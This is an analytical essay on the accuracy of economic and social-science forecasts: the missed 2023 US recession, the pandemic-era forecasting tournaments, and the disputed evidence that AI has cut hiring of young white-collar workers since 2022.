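Both figures date from early 2026. BEA (2024) had estimated 2.5% and 3.1% in February 2024. BEA revised all quarters from 2021 onwards again in September 2026 (*Information on 2026 Annual Updates*), so the figures may have changed slightly.

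Gascon's *Professional Forecasters' Outlook for 2023 and Caveats Based on Past Performance* gives the Blue Chip consensus from December 2022 and the typical size of its past errors. The table adds the outcomes.

| 2023 | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Average miss, 1993–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.3% | 2.9% | +2.6 | 1.0 |
| Consumer price inflation | 4.0% | 4.1% | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.4% | 3.6% | −0.8 | 0.5 |
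| Ten-year Treasury yield | 3.8% | 4.0% | +0.2 | 0.6 |

The growth error was 2.6 times the average miss. If misses follow a bell curve, one this large should happen about once in 26 years. Even the ten most optimistic forecasters predicted average growth of only 1.3%. The error is still 2.0 percentage points if growth is measured by the average of GDP and gross domestic income, which rose 2.3%, according to FRED's *Real average of GDP and GDI*. Gross domestic income adds up what people and firms earn and should in principle equal GDP, but it grew more slowly in 2023.

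The 16 economists in the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022) expected US output to shrink at an annual rate of 1.0% in the second half of 2023. Output instead grew at about 4.0%, based on quarterly levels in YCharts' *US Real GDP*. That was 5.0 percentage points above the forecast and faster than in the first half.

The inflation forecast for 2023, unlike those for 2021, was almost exactly right. But forecasters were wrong about how much the fall in inflation would reduce output and jobs.

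### The yield curve

The yield curve compares interest rates on short-term and long-term government debt. The ten-year rate is roughly the average short-term rate investors expect over the next ten years, plus a premium for tying up money for that long. It is usually above the three-month rate. The curve "inverts" when the ten-year rate falls below the three-month rate, which happens when investors expect the Fed to cut rates a lot, as it normally does in a recession. The curve inverted before all eight American recessions from 1969 to 2020, with one well-known false alarm in 1966.

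The New York Fed converts the gap between the two rates into a probability. In a version its economists published in 2006, the chance of being in a recession twelve months later is Φ(−0.53 − 0.63 × gap). The gap is the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate, in percentage points, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the number in brackets. A gap of +1 gives a 12% chance. The gap was about −0.75 in December 2022, which gives 48%, and about −1.7 in May 2023, which gives 71%.

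An inverted yield curve shows that investors expect lower interest rates, but it doesn't show why. If inflation falls from 4% to 2%, the Fed can cut its rate by two percentage points without changing the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing. Investors in late 2022 expected inflation to fall, so part of the inversion was compatible with steady growth.

Inversions can also help cause recessions. Banks borrow short-term and lend long-term, so they lend less when short-term rates are higher than long-term rates. This effect was probably weaker than usual in 2023. Many households and companies had borrowed at low fixed rates in 2020 and 2021, so higher rates affected them slowly. The indicator's record is also short, and one of its eight successes was the 2020 recession, which the pandemic caused.

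### Past disinflations

Forecasters also looked at what had happened when the Fed raised rates quickly to reduce inflation. The increases of the 1970s and early 1980s ended in recessions, and unemployment reached 10.8% in the last one. In 1994–95 the Fed doubled its rate from 3% to 6% and the economy kept growing, but inflation was only about 3% then, so the Fed was preventing a surge rather than reversing one.

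The sacrifice ratio is the extra unemployment usually needed to lower inflation by one percentage point. Economists count it in point-years, where one point-year is one percentage point of extra unemployment for one year. In June 2022 Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, said that containing inflation would take five years of 6% unemployment, two years of 7.5% or one year of 10%. Each of these equals five point-years above a normal rate of 5%. Instead, PCE inflation fell from 5.9% over 2022 to 2.8% over 2023, by BEA's early estimate, with almost no rise in unemployment.

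The ratio comes mostly from episodes in which the Fed brought inflation down by reducing demand. Inflation caused by shortages can fall without job losses when the shortages end. Axios reports that Summers later credited cheaper oil and other commodities, and the Fed's credibility. If people believe the Fed will bring inflation down, they ask for smaller pay rises, and inflation can fall with less unemployment.

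### Vacancies without layoffs

In mid-2022 economists also argued about whether job vacancies could fall far without a large rise in unemployment. Summers, Olivier Blanchard and Alex Domash pointed out that this had never happened. Christopher Waller and Andrew Figura of the Fed replied that vacancies were high enough to fall a long way with only a small rise in unemployment.

In a standard model, monthly hires depend on vacancies, with an exponent of about 0.3, and on the number of unemployed people, with an exponent of 0.7. Suppose unemployment starts at 3.6% and vacancies fall by 25%. If the layoff rate stays the same, unemployment settles at about 4.0%. If the layoff rate also rises by 25%, unemployment settles at about 5.4%.

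Vacancies fell by about a quarter, from roughly 12 million in March 2022 to 9 million at the end of 2023, and unemployment rose from 3.6% to about 3.8%. Employers stopped advertising jobs they were struggling to fill and mostly kept the workers they had. Earlier falls in vacancies came with mass layoffs, so the historical pattern combined the effects of fewer vacancies and of layoffs on unemployment.

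### Shocks that offset each other

In 2021 and 2022 several shocks pushed inflation in the same direction. In 2023 several shocks pushed output in opposite directions.

- **Supply.** Delivery times returned to normal, carmakers could get microchips again, and US crude oil fell from about $120 a barrel in June 2022 to about $70 a year later.
- **Savings.** Households had received relief payments during the pandemic and spent less than usual. Economists at the San Francisco Fed estimated that these extra savings peaked at about $2.1 trillion in August 2021, and people were still spending them in 2023.
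- **Government borrowing.** In December 2022 an economist quoted by Fox Business listed the end of fiscal stimulus among the threats to growth. But the federal deficit roughly doubled in the 2023 fiscal year, from about $1 trillion to $2 trillion, leaving out the accounting for student loan cancellation.
- **Immigration.** The Congressional Budget Office estimated net immigration of 3.3 million in 2023, against about 0.9 million a year in the 2010s. New arrivals filled vacancies and also spent money.

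| Force | Effect on output | Effect on inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Down | Down |
| Recovering supply | Up | Down |
| Savings and government borrowing | Up | Up |
| Immigration | Up | Small or unclear |

This pattern could explain why the inflation forecasts were accurate and the growth forecasts were not. Higher rates and recovering supply both lowered inflation, so a forecaster who attributed too much of the fall to the Fed could still get the total right. But higher rates reduced growth while other forces raised it, so the same mistake of underrating those other forces would make a growth forecast too low. Nobody can say precisely how much each force contributed.

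### Wrong or unlucky

The table gives the Brier score that each recession forecast would have earned either way (lower is better).

| Forecast | Probability | Score if a recession had come | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Goldman Sachs | 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Frankel, for 2023 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bloomberg survey | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Bloomberg Economics | 100% | 0 | 1 |

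The 100% forecast gave the actual outcome zero probability, so its penalty would be infinite on the logarithmic score used in the 2022 forecasting contest. Even if the model's figure was 99.5% before rounding, such a forecast should fail only once in 200 times. A model can produce numbers this extreme when it is fitted to many indicators but only a few past recessions, because some combination of indicators will then separate those recessions perfectly from every other period.

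The professional forecasters, by contrast, put the chance of a fall in GDP at 47.2%. If such forecasts are accurate, GDP should fall slightly less than half the time, so one year's outcome gives only a little information about their accuracy. For example, someone who started out thinking the true chance of a recession was equally likely to be 15% or 70% should be 74% confident in the lower figure after a year without one.

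Luck played a part in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March, and the crisis might have spread if regulators had not guaranteed all its deposits. Forecasters also could not have been expected to foresee so much immigration. But luck explains the absence of a recession better than it explains growth of 2.9%. If the economy had narrowly avoided a recession, growth should have been close to zero, yet the weakest quarter of the year grew at an annual rate of about 2.5%. The consensus underestimated likely growth, and nearly all forecasters made the same error.

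### Delayed effects

Another defence is that the forecasters were wrong only about the timing. Higher rates can take a year or more to reduce spending, and by July 2023 many economists had pushed back their recession forecasts instead of dropping them. Daniel reports that Bank of America's chief US economist, who had expected a mild recession by the end of 2022, by then expected one in 2024. Bloomberg's survey still put the figure at 58%.

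GDP grew 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, according to FRED data from before the latest revision. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives revised figures showing that growth nearly stalled twice in 2025, at 0.1% in the first quarter and 0.2% in the fourth. Earlier official data had shown a small fall in early 2025, so whether GDP fell in a given quarter can depend on which version of the data is used. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

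The labour market gives more support to the idea of a delay. Unemployment averaged 4.0% in 2024, not far below the 4.3% that professional forecasters had expected. In July 2024 it reached 4.3%, enough to trigger the Sahm rule, which signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low of the past year. No recession followed. Sahm had warned that the rule might mislead this time because immigration was adding jobseekers, whereas unemployment in past recessions rose mainly through layoffs.

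A recession forecast will eventually come true if its date keeps being pushed back. With the usual 15% chance of a recession each year, the chance of at least one in four years is 48%, so a recession by 2026 would have been weak evidence that the 2022 forecasts were right. A lasting drag on growth from high interest rates is also hard to rule out, because by 2025 a boom in AI investment was adding to growth and could have hidden that drag.

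## Social scientists' forecasts of social change, 2020–2021

Psychologists and sociologists mostly explain how people behave and rarely make forecasts, whereas economists forecast growth and inflation every quarter and can check how they did. Some psychological and sociological theories are about how people respond to disease, isolation and threat, so the pandemic was a good test of whether those theories can also be used to make predictions.

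### The two tournaments

In spring 2020 Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and his colleagues invited researchers to forecast how American society would change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the results. Teams received monthly data on 12 measures from January 2017 to March 2020. They chose which measures to forecast and could use any method to predict monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. In this first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts.

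The second tournament, in November 2020, gave teams the data up to September and asked them to forecast the six months to April 2021. The original teams could revise their forecasts and 34 new ones joined, for a total of 120 teams and 546 forecasts. Accurate teams won recognition but no money.

The organisers also paid 802 Americans to make forecasts from the same data in June 2020. Three simple statistical methods served as further benchmarks. One drew values at random from the past data, one took random steps based on past monthly changes, and one extended a straight line fitted to a random stretch of the data.

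The accuracy measure was the mean absolute scaled error, a forecast's average miss divided by the average monthly change in the historical data. A score of 1 means the forecast missed by as much as the series usually moved in a month. That is hard to achieve for forecasts that run up to 13 months past the last data point. If a series drifts at random, a "no change" forecast should score about 2.7 in the first tournament and 2.1 in the second, even without a structural break. The teams' average scores ranged from 1.04 on the easiest series to 5.92 on the hardest in the first tournament, and from 0.83 to 4.19 in the second.

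A forecast can have a high score even when its error is small. In the first tournament, the best forecast of implicit bias against African Americans missed by only 0.03 on average, on a measure that had averaged 0.32. It still scored 4.55 because the measure had barely moved from month to month before the pandemic.

### How the scientists compared

The table shows where the scientists were significantly more accurate than each comparison group. The bias measures come from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers rate their own attitudes (explicit bias) and take a test of how quickly they pair groups with words or roles (implicit bias). Gender–career bias is the tendency to associate men with careers and women with family.

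| Measure | Source | Beat the public, first tournament | Beat all three statistical methods, first tournament | Beat all three statistical methods, second tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Twitter posts | Yes | No | No |
| Political polarization | Gallup polls on the president | Yes | No | No |
| Explicit gender–career bias | Project Implicit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Implicit gender–career bias | Project Implicit | Yes | No | Yes |
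| Explicit and implicit bias against African Americans | Project Implicit | No | No | Yes, both |
| Explicit and implicit bias against Asian Americans | Project Implicit | No | No | Yes, both |
| Support for Democrats and for Republicans | Polls on voting for Congress | No | No | No |
| Positive and negative sentiment | Twitter posts | No | No | No |

The Collaborative's conclusion that social scientists were on average no more accurate than the public or simple statistical models is a little harsh. The scientists' estimated error was lower than the public's in 11 of the 12 series, though the gap was usually too small to rule out chance. The supplement to the accepted manuscript, *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* by Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, reports a simpler test for one overall difference across all the series. In that test the scientists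 were significantly more accurate, but the difference explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

The main test also scored each team and each member of the public separately, although the paper describes the public's forecasts as a combined forecast. The result therefore applies to a typical team, and a combined forecast from the scientists might have compared differently with the public's.

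Beating all three statistical methods is a strict test. Grossmann and colleagues defend it by comparing the methods to safety checks on a nuclear reactor, which has to pass every one. But a forecaster uses only one method per series, and nobody knew in May 2020 which of the three would be best. Scientists beat the average of the three methods on three series in the first tournament and seven in the second. In the second tournament, the methods' errors were on average 43% larger than the scientists'. Grossmann and colleagues call this difference small, but it is about twice the Bank of England's lead over a simple equation when forecasting inflation one year ahead.

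The benchmarks were also weaker than they could have been, because their random draws added noise. For life satisfaction in the first tournament, random draws from the past scored 2.71, while repeating the historical average would have scored 1.36 and beaten the typical team. Using the average would also have shrunk the scientists' lead on explicit gender–career bias, the only series in that tournament where they beat all three benchmarks.

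### What went with accuracy

About half the forecasts came from statistical models of past data, and about 40% relied on theory or intuition alone. Forecasts that used past data were more accurate in both tournaments. In the first, they were also significantly more accurate than the public's, while forecasts based on theory or intuition alone were not. Teams did better when they used simpler statistical methods, and when their members had published on the topic or had entered forecasting tournaments before. Teams' confidence in their forecasts and their ratings of their own expertise had no clear relationship with accuracy.

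The abstract also says interdisciplinary teams were more accurate, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the Forecasting Collaborative analysed all the factors together, the effect of a multidisciplinary team was not statistically significant. Together, the strategies and team characteristics explained only about 4% of the variation in scores, far less than the choice of series did.

The winning methods varied a lot. In the first tournament, the winner on life satisfaction guessed without using any information. The winner in the second assumed that satisfaction would slowly return to its level before the pandemic, and scored 0.36. Some winning forecasts used theory, such as the best one for Republican support in the first tournament, which drew on research suggesting that threats make people more conservative. Only one of the 12 series had the same winner in both tournaments, so winning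 the first tournament was a poor predictor of success in the second.

### What the pandemic did to the forecasts

Many series moved more than the teams expected. In the first tournament, the average score improved from 3.16 for the first six months to 2.59 for the last six (lower is better), although forecasts usually get worse with a longer horizon. Most forecasts started close to the values of early 2020. Many series moved away from those values and began to return after about six months, so forecasts that had stayed near the old level became more accurate without anyone changing them. The old model in the four-period example improved in the same way when the mean moved back.

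Forecasts were too low for support for both parties, polarization, life satisfaction and negative sentiment, and too high for bias against African Americans. The error on bias may have had little to do with the pandemic. A police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests spread across the country. This was ten days after the organisers' stated date for first-tournament submissions, though some teams joined as late as mid-June. Forecasts of this bias were much more accurate in the second tournament, when teams had data from that summer. The Collaborative suggests that Floyd's death caused the shift in bias but calls this explanation speculative.

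Teams that took the course of COVID-19 into account were no more accurate than teams that ignored it. Their theories could have been right but their COVID-19 forecasts wrong. Grossmann and colleagues tested this by checking whether teams with worse forecasts of cases and deaths also had worse forecasts of social change, and found no significant link. The test is weak because few teams seem to have supplied COVID-19 forecasts.

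Teams that took part in both tournaments forecast November 2020 to April 2021 more accurately once they had new data. Their score improved from 2.54 for forecasts made in spring 2020 to 1.99 for those made that autumn. The Collaborative attributes the improvement to the extra data rather than the shorter horizon, because distant months had not been harder to forecast in the first tournament. But those months were easier partly because the series were returning to their old levels, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of new data from that of a shorter horizon.

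Teams that revised their forecasts after seeing a summary of their earlier errors did no better than teams that joined in November and had the same data.

### Psychologists' predictions in spring 2020

Most predictions that reach the public are made without a dataset or a model. *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023) examines this kind, using 719 statements that 213 psychologists made to the news media between mid-March and mid-May 2020. Of these statements, 28% were predictions and 27% were outside the speaker's field. Nearly half came with no justification, and only about a fifth of the justifications referred to research.

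In April and early May 2020, the researchers asked 717 scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, to predict how much various aspects of American life would change over the next six months, one year and two years. The researchers could check predictions for ten of these aspects against good national data after six months, and for five after a year. The table shows the share of scientists who got the direction of change right.

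| Aspect of American life | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarization | 73% | – |
| Trust in other people | 61% | – |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Birth rate | – | 54% |
| Traditionalism | 50% | – |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | – |
| Individualism | 35% | – |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% | – |

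On average, 50.5% of the social scientists' six-month predictions had the right direction, about the same as chance. After a year, the figure was 35.1%, clearly worse. A sample of 394 other Americans did about as well as the scientists.

The average does not show that the scientists mostly agreed with one another and were often right or wrong together. In the table, 89% were right about depression and 13% about life satisfaction, whereas random guessing would have put every figure near 50%. The majority view was right about the direction of change for five of the ten aspects and wrong for four, with a tie on traditionalism. The average also depends heavily on which aspects were in the survey, and Hutcherson and colleagues acknowledge that ten is a small number.

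Even where most of the surveyed scientists had the direction right at six months, they usually overestimated the size of the change, whereas the tournament teams had tended to underestimate it. The way the questions were asked may explain the difference. The teams started from a chart of past data in which most series moved little, while the surveyed scientists saw no data and answered on a scale from a 50% fall to a 50% rise.

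The survey's starting point may also have lowered the scientists' measured accuracy. By April 2020 the pandemic had probably already reduced life satisfaction, so someone who expected it to stay low could have predicted a "decrease" and been marked wrong when it partly recovered. But a follow-up survey suggests this wasn't the whole explanation. In autumn 2020, the researchers asked 270 scientists how much each aspect had changed since the end of April. The starting point was now explicit and the changes had already happened, yet only 51.9% of the answers had the right direction, and the errors were on the same aspects as before.

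Hutcherson and colleagues also use this result to answer the defence that the predictions failed because governments acted on the warnings and prevented the harm. If so, scientists looking back should have noticed that the harm had not occurred. But their retrospective estimates for depression and wellbeing were generally more extreme and less accurate than the earlier predictions. Most of the relevant data were not yet public, however, so the scientists were judging largely from news and personal experience.

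### Does expertise help?

The two studies seem to disagree about expertise. Tournament teams with publications on a topic were more accurate, but survey respondents who reported expertise in an area were no more accurate in it. Publications and self-reported expertise are different measures, and self-reported expertise did not predict accuracy in the tournaments either. *When expert predictions fail* (2024), a later review, finds no conclusive evidence that expertise in a field improves forecasts of social change. That conclusion seems fair, because the effect of publications in the tournaments was statistically significant but very small.

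Both studies suggest that training is part of the problem. Social scientists learn to test explanations, often in laboratory experiments on individuals, and few learn to forecast a time series. An effect that is real in a laboratory may be too small to notice in a whole country, or other changes may outweigh it. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the experts*, Grossmann says that someone may be able to explain a phenomenon without being able to predict it. The Collaborative says that social scientists might forecast better in calmer times. Both tournaments took place during the pandemic, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the error came from the pandemic rather than the methods.

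Grawitch agrees in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail* that experts are often poor forecasters, but argues that this shows less about expertise than people think. A psychologist who cannot forecast national loneliness may still know how to treat a lonely patient. But the public expects psychologists to forecast well. When Hutcherson and colleagues asked 203 Americans in March 2021 who would best predict the pandemic's effects on things like depression and violence, psychologists ranked near the top, above economists and epidemiologists.

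## AI and the fall in white-collar hiring since 2022

The social scientists in the two tournaments could check their forecasts against agreed data, but there is no agreed figure for AI's effect on employment so far, so anyone forecasting its future effects has little to learn from. American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). AI could be the cause, since ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, but several other changes could also explain the fall.

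### What else changed

| Change | Timing | How it could reduce white-collar hiring |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve raises interest rates | March 2022 to July 2023 | Borrowing costs more, and investors want profits sooner |
| The pandemic hiring boom ends | From 2022 | Firms that hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 need fewer new people |
| A US tax rule on research costs takes effect | From 2022 | Software developers become more expensive after tax |
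| Remote work spreads | From 2020 | Novices are harder to train at a distance |
| Offshoring grows | Gradual | Skilled workers cost less in countries such as India, where the World Economic Forum (2025) reports that US firms are expanding |
| The pandemic disrupts education | From 2020 | Some graduates may have weaker skills |
| The United States raises tariffs and restricts immigration | From 2025 | Costs and uncertainty rise, and the labour force grows more slowly |

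The tax rule is the least familiar of these. Suppose a software company has $1 million in revenue and spends it all on developers' salaries, so it makes no profit. Before 2022 it owed no federal income tax. From 2022 it had to spread the deduction over several years and could claim only a tenth in the first, so it owed 21% of the remaining $900,000, which is $189,000. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States.

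AI can also lead to job losses even when it doesn't take over anyone's work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, notes that some firms appear to be laying people off to free up cash for AI investment.

### Comparing exposed jobs with the rest

The standard method sorts occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. It then compares how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. This comparison cancels out anything that affects all occupations equally.

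Suppose employment falls 12% in jobs exposed to AI and 4% in others, a gap of 8 percentage points. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, which higher interest rates may have hit harder.

| Change in employment | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | −12% | −4% | 8 points |
| Due to higher interest rates | −6% | −3% | 3 points |
| Remainder | −6% | −1% | 5 points |

That leaves 5 points for AI, provided nothing else affected the two groups differently. The result depends heavily on the interest rate estimate. If higher rates instead cut exposed jobs by 9%, only 2 points remain for AI.

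The two causes may also interact. Expensive credit might push firms to seek savings from AI that they would otherwise have ignored. If each cause alone would have widened the gap by 3 points, the other 2 of the 8 points come from the interaction. An analyst would then attribute 5 points to AI after subtracting the effect of interest rates first, but only 3 after subtracting the effect of AI first.

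The gap doesn't measure total job losses either. Suppose each group has 100 jobs, and AI leads firms to hire four fewer people into exposed jobs, and those four people find jobs in the other group instead. Exposed jobs fall 4% and other jobs rise 4%, so the gap is 8 points although total employment is unchanged. If AI reduced employment equally in both groups, the gap would be zero.

### What payroll records show

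The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and was last revised in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The study sorts occupations into five exposure groups, using ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 of how susceptible each job's tasks are to language models.

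They find no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

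Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. Part of the gap could therefore reflect young people moving into other kinds of work, as in the example of the two groups of 100 jobs. But total employment grew in every older age group, so young people as a whole still fell behind.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Base pay moved similarly in more and less exposed jobs, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations.

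The strongest evidence that AI caused the fall comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people give to its model Claude and whether Claude does the task for them or helps them do it. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where Claude mostly does the task. It did not fall in the same way where Claude mostly helps, and the link weakens steadily with age. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. But offshoring could produce a similar one, because jobs that a firm can hand over to a chatbot may also be easier to hand over to a contractor abroad.

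### What happens when other causes are taken into account

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by accounting for them in the comparison. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018. I calculated the 95% intervals from their standard errors.

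| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | −1 to 20 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Education is the only one of these that makes a large difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two readings. The smaller figure is better if education stands in for a separate problem, such as the disruption of schools and universities during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better. The data can't easily settle this because there are almost no highly educated, unexposed jobs to compare with. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above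 35%.

The interest rate result is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from Fed decisions before 2020 and mostly picks up industries that make goods, so construction counts as very sensitive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. If it does, controlling for it would barely change the gap even if interest rates had caused much of the gap.

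They also compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's jobs equally. For example, if a bank cuts all hiring by a fifth because its funding costs have risen, the cut doesn't affect the comparison. Earlier versions of the paper led with this estimate, a decline of 13% in data to July 2025 and 16% in data to September 2025. The latest version still finds a decline, but the precision of the estimate depends on the sample. After they improved the matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones, the within-firm estimates changed more than the raw gaps did.

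The new headline figure of 19% does not adjust for firms, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 13% and 16%. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in the July 2025 data, so it has grown by less than the three headlines suggest.

### The timing problem

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the downturn began too early for AI to be the main cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument rests mostly on dates and job advertisements that others can check. Advertised vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Nearly half of the eventual fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023.

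Firms could hardly have reorganised that fast. OpenAI only let other companies build on ChatGPT's technology in March 2023, and only launched a version with security assurances for large companies that August. In late 2023 fewer than 6% of large American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. By the third quarter of 2025 adoption had climbed to 12%. (Surveys of workers find that nearly half use AI, which suggests that many do so without their firm having reorganised anything.)

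Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that a hiring freeze automatically shrinks the youngest age group. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members because no new 22-year-olds replace those who turn 23. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. If higher interest rates cut hiring most in jobs exposed to AI, young workers in those jobs would therefore appear to be hit especially hard even if firms had treated all ages alike. Advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed jobs did fall roughly in parallel.

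Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept part of the timing argument. In their within-firm comparison, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, so they think other factors at least partly caused the earlier fall. They concede a lot about 2022 and 2023, but the later decline is more plausible as an effect of AI, since the tools were better by then and more firms had them.

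They respond to the point about ageing in their August 2026 paper. The gap also appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people enter exposed and unexposed occupations at more similar ages. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Any effect of higher rates should eventually fade, although firms still adjusting to the end of cheap credit could keep hiring low for some time.

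The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same study of interest rates, by Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that higher rates hit workers in easily automated jobs hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its data and find that the occupations most exposed to AI are less sensitive to rates on average. Both can be right, because the jobs that were easily automated before 2020 probably differed from those that language models can do.

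Vacancies are also an imperfect guide to hiring. In early 2020, job advertisements fell more in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, but ADP's records show that hiring fell less in them.

The size of the loss depends on where the comparison starts. In the ADP data, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed jobs up to mid-2020, then lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss had happened by November 2022, which returned the gap to its 2018–2019 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a pandemic boom would explain only that first part of the loss, so the other 17 points need another explanation.

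This is a good argument against the simplest version of the hiring-boom theory, but the same numbers are also a problem for the AI explanation. On average, exposed jobs lost ground no faster after ChatGPT than before it. The fall was 13 points over about 29 months before ChatGPT, or 0.45 points a month, and 17 points over the next 43 months, or 0.40 points a month. Either one cause other than ChatGPT was at work throughout, or AI began to have an effect just as an earlier cause ended.

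### Studies that found little or no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard used detailed Danish data to estimate AI's effect on earnings and hours. Iscenko and Curto Millet summarise the result as a precise zero, meaning that even the largest plausible effects are small. Workplaces that adopted AI did not create or cut jobs any differently from others. Young workers' employment fell in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison indicates that AI did not cause the fall.

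The Budget Lab at Yale University found no break in overall US employment trends after ChatGPT's release. According to McKinsey, the Budget Lab more recently still saw no clear effect of AI across the economy, but regarded the growing divergence between younger and older graduates as consistent with an effect on early careers.

The third comes from Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank that also published Iscenko and Curto Millet's paper. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and found that unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*.

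The American null results partly agree with the payroll study, which also finds no widespread job losses. The household survey has too few young people in each occupation to reliably test the payroll study's narrower claim about young workers. It also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never been hired doesn't count towards any occupation. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, unemployment by occupation will miss much of its effect. The Danish result is harder to reconcile with the payroll study because it covers early-career workers directly, but Danish firms may have responded differently or later.

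A more serious problem for the payroll study is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Among the youngest workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data and 2.2 points in the survey, too small to rule out chance. The survey's weights changed in 2024 because the Census Bureau revised its estimates of immigration. Without weights, the survey's gap is 4.7 points, still about a third of the ADP gap.

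The two sources give similar results in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points at ADP's clients and 21.3 in the survey. They differ in education, health and public administration. The gap among young office workers therefore looks real, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) found almost the reverse of the payroll study. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and detected no effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude heavily. The effect was largest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners, which is surprising because people use AI mostly for office work. Low-paid workers had unusually large pay rises when employers were short of staff in 2021 and 2022, so the end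 of those rises may explain some of the effect.

Remote work is another contested cause. McKinsey reports that economists at the New York Fed attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to it. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data, the link remained. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. There is evidence that firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt AI, so researchers may never be able to fully separate the two causes.

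### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Several recent studies, including the Danish one, compare firms that use AI with other firms. This is more direct than measuring exposure, which only shows which jobs AI could affect, but firms don't adopt AI at random. A growing firm may buy AI tools and hire people at the same time, which makes AI look good for jobs, while a struggling firm may buy them as part of a round of cuts.

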